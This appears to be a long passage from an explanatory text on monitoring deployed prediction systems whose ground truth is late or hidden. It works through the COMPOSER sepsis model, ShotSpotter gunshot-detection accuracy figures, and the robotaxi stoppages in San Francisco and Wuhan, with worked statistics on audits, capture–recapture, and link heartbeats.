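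Rejecting records leaves few septic patients without an alert, because the model runs again every hour and new test results can make a record acceptable. Typically, about 1% of septic patients had all their septic hours rejected. At Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. However, the reported share of alarms that were real rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. At a similar sensitivity, that reduction in false alarms should have raised the share far more, so the published figures are not quite consistent.

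It is less clear what a nurse should do about a patient whose result is indeterminate. The alert appears only for scores above a threshold, so the nurse gets no alert for an indeterminate result, just as for a low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating the reasons for indeterminate results, so that a record with too many gaps could lead to a recommendation for more blood tests. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate results, since a rise could mean that the model needs retraining.

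### Fewer deaths at one of two hospitals

COMPOSER went live in two UCSD emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 septic patients from the next 145 days with 5,065 from the previous 705 days. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. In about 55% of cases they chose "will notify MD immediately", and those patients got antibiotics sooner.

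After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier data predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 additional survivors. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. That prediction accounts for factors including the season, the number of patients and COVID-19.

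The study was not randomised, and no UCSD emergency department ran without COMPOSER for comparison. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital and did not change significantly at the other. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The result agrees with *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a pooled analysis in which alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. Since those studies used various alert systems, some of COMPOSER's benefit may come from having an alert at all.

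The labels could also have changed. The number of patients who met the definition of sepsis rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alerts led doctors to test and treat milder infections, those patients would count as septic and lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one. If the roughly 110 additional patients were all mild cases who survived, the death rate among the others would be about 10.5%. The two groups had similar ages, blood lactate levels and organ-damage scores, which counts against this explanation.

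*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of UCSD's system that keeps the conformal check. When COMPOSER's score is in an uncertain range, this version uses a language model to consider 19 possible conditions, including illnesses that resemble sepsis.

### Faults in the record

COMPOSER's software collects data from the live hospital record every hour. A blood test may be late, or a doctor may never have ordered it. A laboratory may change its units or give a test a new code that the software does not recognise. The connection to the laboratory may fail while the rest of the record keeps updating. The model still produces a score despite most of these faults.

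| Check | Example of a rule | Fault it finds | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of patients with a lactate result in the past day | A new test code that the software ignores | Old results copied forward as new |
| Range | Body temperature between 25 and 45 °C | A temperature recorded in Fahrenheit | Wrong units that still give a possible value |
| Freshness | Time since the blood sample, and since the laboratory's last message | A stopped feed | Old results stamped with their time of arrival |
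| Consistency | Mean blood pressure lies between the lower and upper readings | Swapped columns | An error that affects all related values alike |

A range check on lactate is not enough to catch a change of units. A healthy result of 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. If the laboratory switches to mg/dL and the software still assumes mmol/L, a healthy patient appears to have a lactate of 9 mmol/L, which is dangerous but possible, so it passes the check. The fault becomes obvious only when the monitor compares the value with the patient's other signs or with other patients' results, which would also appear to have risen overnight.

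Boussina and colleagues use a dashboard that checks whether the median of every input stays within limits taken from the training data. This would reveal the lactate error if it affected every patient. If it affected only the 30% of results that came from one laboratory, the overall median would move to about what was previously the 71st percentile, which is probably still within the limits. Checking each laboratory's median separately would reveal the error in that case too.

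Missing values are harder to handle. COMPOSER carries the last known result forward and reduces its influence with age. After δ hours, the result has a weight of

w = 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

where the model learns α for each kind of measurement. With α = 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. The program first rescales the values so that zero is the average, which means that an old result fades towards normal. This is sensible for a single old test. But if the laboratory feed fails, a patient whose last lactate was dangerously high will look a little healthier every hour. The conformal check may eventually reject the record, but an alarm on the age of the feed's last message would come much sooner.

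Doctors order lactate tests when they suspect sepsis, so the absence of a test is informative too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that version 2 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore come from detecting doctors' suspicion. The restriction may also have changed which patients were counted, since a measure based on precision and recall improved while the AUROC fell.

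### Late and changing labels

A sepsis label takes days to become final. The UCSD study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and signs of organ damage. If a hospital calculates its monthly figures on the last day of the month, patients who are still on their second day of antibiotics will count as non-septic, and correct alerts for them will look false. The hospital should leave out patients whose labels could still change.

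Definitions of sepsis also vary. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three common definitions. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not affect the results.

| Definition | Main use | Septic visits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |

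If a hospital switched from the surveillance definition of sepsis to the quality-reporting one, its model's AUROC would rise from 0.85 to 0.94 even though the model hadn't changed. The hospital therefore needs to recalculate its old figures whenever it changes the definition. Billing codes provide many labels at little cost, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* warns that such substitute labels can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

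### When a good alert prevents the outcome

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a model that predicts septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, raises an alert for 100. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would go into shock, as would 10 of the 900 patients without an alert. Nurses respond to every alert, and treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Without treatment after alerts | In the hospital's records |
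|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Patients without an alert who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model looks much worse in the records because treatment prevented some of the cases it correctly predicted. If treatment had prevented all 40 cases, every alert would look false. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes this problem for TREWS, another sepsis system, which estimates the chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Nobody can check that estimate once a patient receives extra treatment.

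The bias can also go the other way. Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. A patient who would otherwise have recovered without a diagnosis then counts as septic, and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced version 2. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the label, because treatment tends to remove deaths and cases of shock from the record but can add diagnoses. Both effects can bias UCSD's biweekly checks of sensitivity and precision.

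### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that this becomes ethically difficult once staff rely on the alerts. UCSD had about 240 septic patients a month, so withholding alerts from 5% of patients would include about 12 septic patients a month. A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity needs 246 septic patients, which would take about 20 months to collect. If the alerts really reduce deaths by 1.9 percentage points, about five of those 246 patients would die who would have lived with the alerts.

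A hospital can instead track death rates or the time to antibiotics. This puts nobody at additional risk, but it doesn't isolate the model's performance. Deaths may stay level because nurses ignore accurate alerts, or fall because winter has ended. Running the model silently before launch, with its alerts hidden from staff, gives cleaner labels, but only for that period. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

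Ansari and colleagues propose to calculate what would have happened without the model. Let D mean that the outcome occurred, A that there was an alert, and CE the model's effect on the overall rate of the outcome. Then

share of alerts that are right = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no alert) / (P(D) − CE)

In the example, the model reduces the rate of shock from 5% to 2%, so CE is −0.03. The corrected share, 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 40%, and the corrected sensitivity, 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80%, both match the true values.

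The hospital doesn't observe CE, so it has to estimate it from the effect of treatment:

CE = (effect on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before × share treated before)

If treatment lowers the risk of shock by 30 percentage points and the alerts raise the share of patients treated from 5% to 15%, CE is −0.30 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 = −0.03. A mistake in the treatment effect makes the result wrong too. With an effect of 20 points instead of 30, the estimated share of correct alerts would be 30%.

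Estimating the treatment effect requires data on everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome, and nobody can test whether something is missing. The method worked well in simulations, but so far it covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas COMPOSER makes one every hour and Epic's model one every 15 minutes. The method also assumes that staff respond only to alerts, so patients without an alert are unaffected. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider clinicians who see the predicted risk itself and treat high-risk patients more often. In that case, the share of negative predictions that prove correct can also look too high.

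### How many patients to audit

A hospital can check its automatic labels by having clinicians read a random sample of records. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

septic patients. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital must label about 246/0.02 = 12,300 patients to find that many. At ten minutes a record, this would take more than 2,000 hours.

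The share of alerts that are right is much easier to measure. If that share is about 20%, the same formula gives a sample size of 246 alerts, which UCSD produces in about a month. However, reviewing alerts can't reveal missed cases. Reviewers can find more missed cases by sampling heavily among patients whose scores were just below the threshold and lightly among the rest. Each case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a missed case from a group sampled at 1 in 10 counts as ten. But a few such cases can change the estimate considerably. If a hospital has caught 197 of an estimated 246 cases, one more missed case from that group lowers its estimated sensitivity from 80% to 77%.

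Small audits can give false reassurance. Dutta and colleagues checked their automatic labels by reviewing 35 random records. Even if all 35 labels were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. And if the records were drawn from all hospital visits, only about one of the 35 would have come from a septic patient.

### Testing again and again

False alarms accumulate over repeated audits, as they do over repeated drift tests, unless the hospital uses a sequential test like those in the previous section. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a family of such tests, e-processes.

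One method works like a series of bets against the model. Suppose a hospital accepts a miss rate of up to 20%. It starts with a total of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 for each septic patient the model missed, and multiplies it by 0.8 for each one the model caught. At a miss rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many patients the hospital audits. If the miss rate is 40%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 30 septic patients, and if it is 30%, after about 150.

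*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* explains that labels may arrive late or in batches, but the delay postpones the alarm. The hospital should enter patients in order of admission. If it enters them as soon as their labels arrive, patients with quick and obvious diagnoses come first, and the model may look better than it is.

A hospital could also use the alerts only while an audit shows that the miss rate is below a limit. This protects patients from a bad model. However, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that in designs of this kind, too few labels can leave the estimate so uncertain that the system switches to its fallback even though the model is safe.

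None of these tests corrects labels that treatment has changed. In the septic-shock example, the model would miss 20% of cases if nobody responded to its alerts, but its miss rate in the records is 50%. The betting test would typically raise an alarm after about 16 recorded cases, even though the model had prevented 30 cases. The test's limit on false alarms applies to the miss rate in the records. To test the model's own miss rate, the hospital would need data from patients whose alerts it had withheld at random, or a causal correction.

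## Gunshot detection: measuring accuracy when the truth is rarely learned

Police who answer a gunshot alert often find an empty street and never learn whether someone fired a gun there, whereas a hospital usually has some record, even if it comes late, of whether a patient had sepsis. ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones, sends such alerts to more than 170 police departments in the United States and abroad. SoundThinking, the company that runs it, says the system is 97% accurate. City auditors found that police recorded a gun-related crime after 9% of alerts in Chicago and confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in New York. These figures measure different things, and none of them is the share of alerts caused by gunfire.

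### From sound to alert

The microphones pick up sudden loud sounds, and software calculates where each sound came from. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so a microphone 343 metres farther from the gun picks up the shot one second later. The difference in arrival time between two microphones places the gun somewhere on a curve, and the curves from several pairs cross where the gun was fired. New York's contract requires a location within 25 metres of the shot. Sound covers that distance in 0.07 seconds, so the microphones' clocks must agree closely.

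The software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire, and an employee at a review centre listens to the rest. According to a company document quoted by AP, reviewers have to consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". They then publish an alert or dismiss the sound. The accuracy figures therefore measure the software and the reviewers together. If reviewers become more cautious about publishing alerts, the number of alerts will fall even if the software and the sounds on the streets haven't changed.

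SoundThinking aims to alert police within 60 seconds of a shot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, from June 2024, gives an average of 43 seconds for 943 alerts in June 2023. Officers arrived on average 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots. This difference of 1 minute 38 seconds leaves out the time between the shot and the alert or call. Including it makes the advantage of an alert 55 seconds plus however long the caller waits before calling. The police argue that callers may wait minutes, and SoundThinking objects that the two averages may cover different shootings.

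Operators can check the microphones without knowing what made a sound. Each microphone can send a regular signal that it is working, and software can look for any that stay silent when nearby ones pick up a loud noise. Without such checks, operators can't tell a dead microphone from a quiet street. None of the published accuracy figures covers the sensors' condition, and New York's police don't know exactly where the sensors are. In Manhattan, the system fell short of its contractual target in 30 of 41 months up to December 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings, and moved or replaced sensors.

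### Errors that customers report

SoundThinking calculates its accuracy from errors police departments report. The company investigates each report and decides whether there was an error. It counts four kinds of error: false alerts, shots it detected but dismissed, shots it never detected, and locations more than 25 metres off. An alert counts as correct if nobody reports an error in it.

Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, confirms an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022 on this definition. Departments reported about 970 of 270,367 alerts (0.36%) as false.

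Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) also tested whether departments that seldom report errors were inflating the result. Leaving out the tenth of departments that reported least lowered the 2021 accuracy only from 97.79% to 97.26%. But this test cannot reveal errors that all departments leave unreported. If every department reported one false alert in ten, the actual rate of false alerts would be 3.6%, and leaving out any department would hardly change the average. Officers who find nothing at the scene usually don't report an error because they don't know whether the alert was false.

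*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company has largely ignored validation testing and error-rate analysis. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) disputes the claim that the company has never published validation test results. But the company's web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* gives only a false-positive rate of 0.5%, attributed to Edgeworth, and describes no test.

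### Evidence that police find

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) reports that police recorded a gun-related crime after 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, or 9.1%. But 8,346 of those alerts have no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the share to 10.9%.

The count of gun-related crimes is also an imperfect measure of gunfire. It includes 239 cases of unlawful handgun possession, in which perhaps nobody fired, and leaves out 766 cases of damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have involved bullet holes. The inspector general concluded that responses to alerts rarely produce evidence of gun crime, and that some evidence may be missing because of poor records.

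ShotSpotter says it is "absolutely false" that it has a high false-positive rate, and cites the 97% figure. In July 2021, Edgeworth Analytics had also criticised a similar count of Chicago alerts by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation.

New York's contract measures performance with a formula:

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

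The target is 90%. If the score for a borough is too low in two months of a quarter, the company owes the city two weeks' fees for that borough. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 105/135, or 78%. If the company had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, the score would have been 270/300, or 90%, without the system finding any more shootings.

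The score equals recall, the share of shootings found, only if every alert is real and the police learn of every miss. If a fifth of those 105 alerts were real, recall was at most 21/(21 + 30), or 41%.

The comptroller's auditors looked instead at what officers found. In June 2023, officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts (13%) as shootings and judged 47 (5%) unfounded, for example because the sound came from firecrackers. Officers found no evidence either way for the other 771 (82%). They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

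The 5% is about 14 times the false-alert rate that Edgeworth calculated for all departments in 2022. New York may have been unusual, but its police also had little reason to report false alerts because the contract doesn't take them into account.

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 97.63% (all customers, 2022) | Share of incidents without a reported error | Unreported errors count as correct |
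| 90% (New York's target) | Alerts as a share of alerts and known misses | False alerts raise the score |
| 9.1% (Chicago, 2020–21) | Share of alerts after which police recorded a gun-related crime | Gunfire that leaves no evidence doesn't count |
| 13% (New York, June 2023) | Share of alerts that officers confirmed | Gunfire that leaves no evidence doesn't count |

In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) replied that finding no evidence of a shooting is not evidence that there was none. Revolvers don't eject their cartridge cases, and people who fire from a car may drive away with the cases still inside. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and officers often can't get access to private cameras at night. The company also supplied recordings that it says are obviously gunfire, although the police never confirmed the shootings. These recordings can show that police fail to confirm some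 real gunfire, but they can't show how often, because the company chose them.

The police add that a later investigation may confirm a shooting, but their tracking report records only the first result, so it omits these delayed labels.

### An unconfirmed alert may still be real

The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) reports that Brad Lander, then comptroller, returned the police department's new contract on procedural grounds. Lander also said the system sends officers to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time. That figure counts all 771 unconfirmed alerts as false. A University of Michigan policy brief on Detroit (2026) similarly describes alerts that led to no confirmed crime as "false positive" reports. Detroit renewed its contract the following month by five votes to four, according to WRGA's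 *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

Suppose police confirm 120 of 1,000 alerts and find no evidence for the other 880. If q is the share of those 880 that are real, then

precision = (120 + 880q) / 1,000

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 12% if q is 0 and 100% if q is 1. Without further information, any value in between is possible. Collecting more alerts of the same kind won't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing labels. Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence, as with the radar detectors, wouldn't avoid the problem either, because checking the calibration requires labels. In New York, the 47 unfounded alerts lower the upper limit a little. If officers classified those and the 122 confirmed shootings correctly, precision in June 2023 was between 13% and 95%.

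The precision estimate depends on how often real gunfire leaves evidence that police find. If they find it half the time, the 120 confirmed alerts imply 240 real ones, and precision is 24%. If they find it one time in five, there were 600 real ones, and precision is 60%. Police could estimate this rate from shootings caught on camera, but cameras tend to cover busy places, where witnesses are also more common.

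A better method is to pick 100 of the unconfirmed alerts at random and investigate them thoroughly, including by searching in daylight and asking neighbours for video. If this confirms 40 as gunshots, estimated precision is about 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.40, or 47%, with a margin of about 8 percentage points. The true precision could be higher, because even a thorough search can miss evidence.

### Finding the shootings that the system missed

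Police can measure recall directly by firing guns into bullet traps at known places and times. If the system detects 54 of 60 shots, its recall in the test is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 95% if the shots are independent. Shots from the same street corner are not independent, so the test needs many locations. The reviewers should not know about the test, because they might listen more carefully if they did. The test also measures location error and delivery time, and a similar test with fireworks would measure false alerts. The results apply only to the guns, places and background noise that the police included.

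Chicago will soon have a chance to run such a test. It dropped ShotSpotter in 2024, and WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to try a new system in six police districts. On 18 November 2026, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

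Police in Phoenix use a rival system, FireFLY, and say that response times in the areas it covers fell from 18 minutes to 12 (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). Faster responses are not a substitute for measuring recall, because they do not show how many shots the system misses.

Hospital records provide another check, because hospitals treat gunshot wounds whether or not there was an alert. But most gunfire injures nobody. New York had 409 shootings with 487 victims in nearly six months of 2024, or about 70 a month, whereas ShotSpotter had sent 940 alerts in one month a year earlier. Hospitals also may not know where a patient was shot, and some shootings happen indoors, where the system isn't meant to detect them.

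Emergency calls cover more shootings, but callers can mistake fireworks for guns, and many people don't call. The Chicago inspector general cites a Brookings Institution study in which only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. That study used ShotSpotter data to count gunfire, so any false alerts would make the reporting rate look too low.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works with two lists of shootings. Suppose sensors find 300 confirmed shootings, callers report 200, and 150 are on both lists. The sensors found 150 of the callers' 200, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all shootings, the total is

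N = 300 × 200 / 150 = 400

The two lists together contain 350 different shootings. The estimated total is about 400, so about 50 are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 380 to 420, accounting only for random variation.

This assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that sensors are just as likely to detect a shooting that nobody reports as one that somebody reports. But a burst of ten shots on a busy street is easier for microphones to detect and for people to notice than a single shot in an alley. The table shows how this can distort the estimate.

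| | Actual shootings | Sensors find | Callers report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud or prolonged | 200 | 180 | 140 | 126 |
| Quiet or brief | 300 | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 200 | 150 |

There were 500 shootings and recall was 60%, but the formula still gives 400 and 75% because the totals for sensors, callers and both are unchanged. Calculating each row separately gives the right answer here, but investigators would need to know which row each shooting belongs in, and the sources would have to be independent within each row.

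Dependence can also make recall look too low. If people see police arriving after an alert, they may not call. Suppose there were 400 shootings, but for this reason nobody called about 50 that would otherwise have been on both lists. Callers would then report 150 shootings, of which the sensors found 100, and the formula would give a total of 450 and a recall of 67% instead of 75%. The Chicago inspector general cites a study in St. Louis in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors were installed. Failing to match a call with an alert for the same shooting also lowers the recall estimate, because it makes the overlap look smaller.

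A third source, such as hospital records, can help detect dependence between the sensors and 911 callers. For outdoor shootings in those records, investigators could compare how often the sensors detected shootings that led to a 911 call and shootings that did not. If the sensors detected 90% of the first group and only 60% of the second, the sensors and callers would not be independent, at least for shootings that injure someone.

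The way police confirm shootings can create dependence too. In New York in June 2023, 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings with an alert (73%) also led to 911 calls, compared with 12.4% in Washington. But New York's police accept a 911 call as confirmation. An alert without a call needed other evidence, such as cartridge cases or a witness, so shootings that nobody called 911 about were less likely to be counted. Capture–recapture would require police to confirm every shooting by the same evidence, whether the report came from a sensor or a caller.

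## Robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan: monitoring the communication link

Robotaxis are driverless taxis that exchange messages with a control centre. A monitor can check this link without knowing the ground truth. Even so, large numbers of cars from two fleets blocked city streets within four months. In San Francisco, the link seems to have worked, but staff at the control centre could not answer fast enough. In Wuhan, about 100 cars stopped on the same evening. According to some reports, the cause was a lost connection, but the company has not published the cause.

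### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog.

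In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed at about noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

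*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of a power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The city warns that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

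Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A monitor that checked only the connection would probably have found nothing wrong, because the messages were getting through.

### A hundred stationary cars in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic officer who said that at least 100 cars had stopped. Some were on expressways. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports some collisions but no injuries. Passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours, according to *China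 stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

The police blamed a "system failure", which could cover many different faults. The evidence for a lost connection is second-hand. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats a passenger's account that the car's screen showed a fault in the driving system and that customer service called it a network fault. A commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop where they were. A faulty server or a bad software update could have had the same effect. As of early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause.

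Some passengers could not get help either. One pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call, and it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

China then suspended new permits for cars that drive without human backup. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Existing services elsewhere continued. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) says regulators finished a review of the industry in late June, and some cities had started issuing permits again by late July. Apollo Go reopened in a few outlying districts of Wuhan in August.

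### What to measure on a link

| Quantity | How a monitor measures it |
|---|---|
| Delay | Time of arrival minus time of sending |
| Jitter (variation in delay) | Spread of recent delays |
| Loss | Gaps in the message numbers |
| Order | A message number lower than one that has already arrived |
| Age of data | Current time minus the time when the sensor took the reading |
| Clock agreement | Comparison with satellite time, or an exchange of timestamps |
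| Integrity | A checksum or authentication code |

The age of the data matters most for the planner. At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so data 200 ms old give a position 5.6 metres behind the car's actual one. If the car sends ten messages a second and each takes 100 ms to arrive, the data are 100 ms old on arrival and 200 ms old by the time the next message replaces them. If that next message is lost, the age rises to 300 ms and the error to 8.3 metres.

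The age of received data can be calculated correctly only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If the receiver's clock is 150 ms slow, data 200 ms old appear to be only 50 ms old. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from three cars and a roadside unit that exchanged data by radio and set their clocks by satellite. According to the paper, three earlier datasets of this kind have synchronisation errors of 30 to 50 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 0.8 to 1.4 metres.

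Without a satellite signal, two computers can compare clocks by exchanging messages. The car sends one at t₁ and the centre receives it at t₂. The centre replies at t₃ and the car receives the reply at t₄. The estimated difference between the clocks is

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

This assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, which may be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on remote assistance from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, gives delays for the robotaxi company Motional of 300 ms from car to operator and 80 ms from operator to car. If timing messages had the same delays, the formula would give a difference of 110 ms between two clocks that agreed.

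An old instruction can arrive after a newer one. If the centre sends "proceed" and then "wait", but "proceed" arrives last, the car could end up proceeding. Numbering the messages lets the car discard the late one. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum. An authentication code prevents this because it also depends on a secret key. The code must cover the message number and time too, or an attacker could record a genuine "proceed" and send it again later.

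### Heartbeats, watchdog timers and expiry times

If no message arrives, the sender may have nothing to report or the link may be broken. So that the receiver can tell which, the sender transmits a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The receiver runs a watchdog timer, which counts down and restarts at each heartbeat. If the timer reaches zero, the receiver assumes it has lost contact. The timer should run on separate hardware so that it does not crash along with the program it monitors.

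Suppose heartbeats come every 100 ms and the timer is set to 350 ms, so it runs out after three missing heartbeats. The detection delay is then 250 to 350 ms, depending on how soon after a heartbeat the link breaks. At 100 km/h, the car travels 7 to 10 metres in that time.

A short timer also causes false alarms. If the link loses 1% of heartbeats at random, three in a row go missing about once in a million heartbeats, or once every 28 hours per car. A fleet of 829 cars would have about 30 such alarms an hour. Real losses also cluster. A bridge that blocks the signal for half a second, for example, removes about five heartbeats in a row. A two-second timer would not go off under the bridge, but the car would travel 56 metres before it detected a real break. The car can use both timers, so that it stops using remote data after 350 ms but starts to pull over only after the connection has been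 down for two seconds or more.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. In San Francisco, a control centre could have sent every heartbeat on time while requests piled up. Heartbeats would be more useful if each one included the longest current wait for an answer.

An expiry time limits how long the receiver may use a message. If the planner can tolerate a position error of e metres for an object moving at speed v, the limit is e/v. For an error of 1 metre, the limit is 36 ms at 100 km/h and 180 ms at 20 km/h. The receiver can extend the limit by predicting the object's movement. If a car brakes at 7 m/s² and the receiver assumes constant speed, the prediction is off by 0.14 metres after 200 ms and by 2.8 metres after 893 ms. Prediction does not help with a pedestrian who has stepped into the road since the last message.

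Advice from remote workers needs an expiry time too, because "the junction is clear" may be true for only a few seconds. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would reject dangerous or outdated advice. But the office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. It is unclear whether old data contributed to the mistake.

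### Why an average delay hides the danger

Suppose link A delivers every message in 119 ms, while link B delivers 99 out of 100 messages in 100 ms and the other in 2 seconds. Both average 119 ms, and B has the lower median. But at ten messages a second, B has a two-second delay every ten seconds on average. If enough consecutive messages are late, a car at 100 km/h could travel more than 50 metres without an update.

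The average delay also leaves out messages that never arrive. If the link breaks completely, the average stays at its last value while the age of the newest data keeps growing. A monitor should therefore track that age, the longest gap between messages, and the delay that only 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 messages exceeds.

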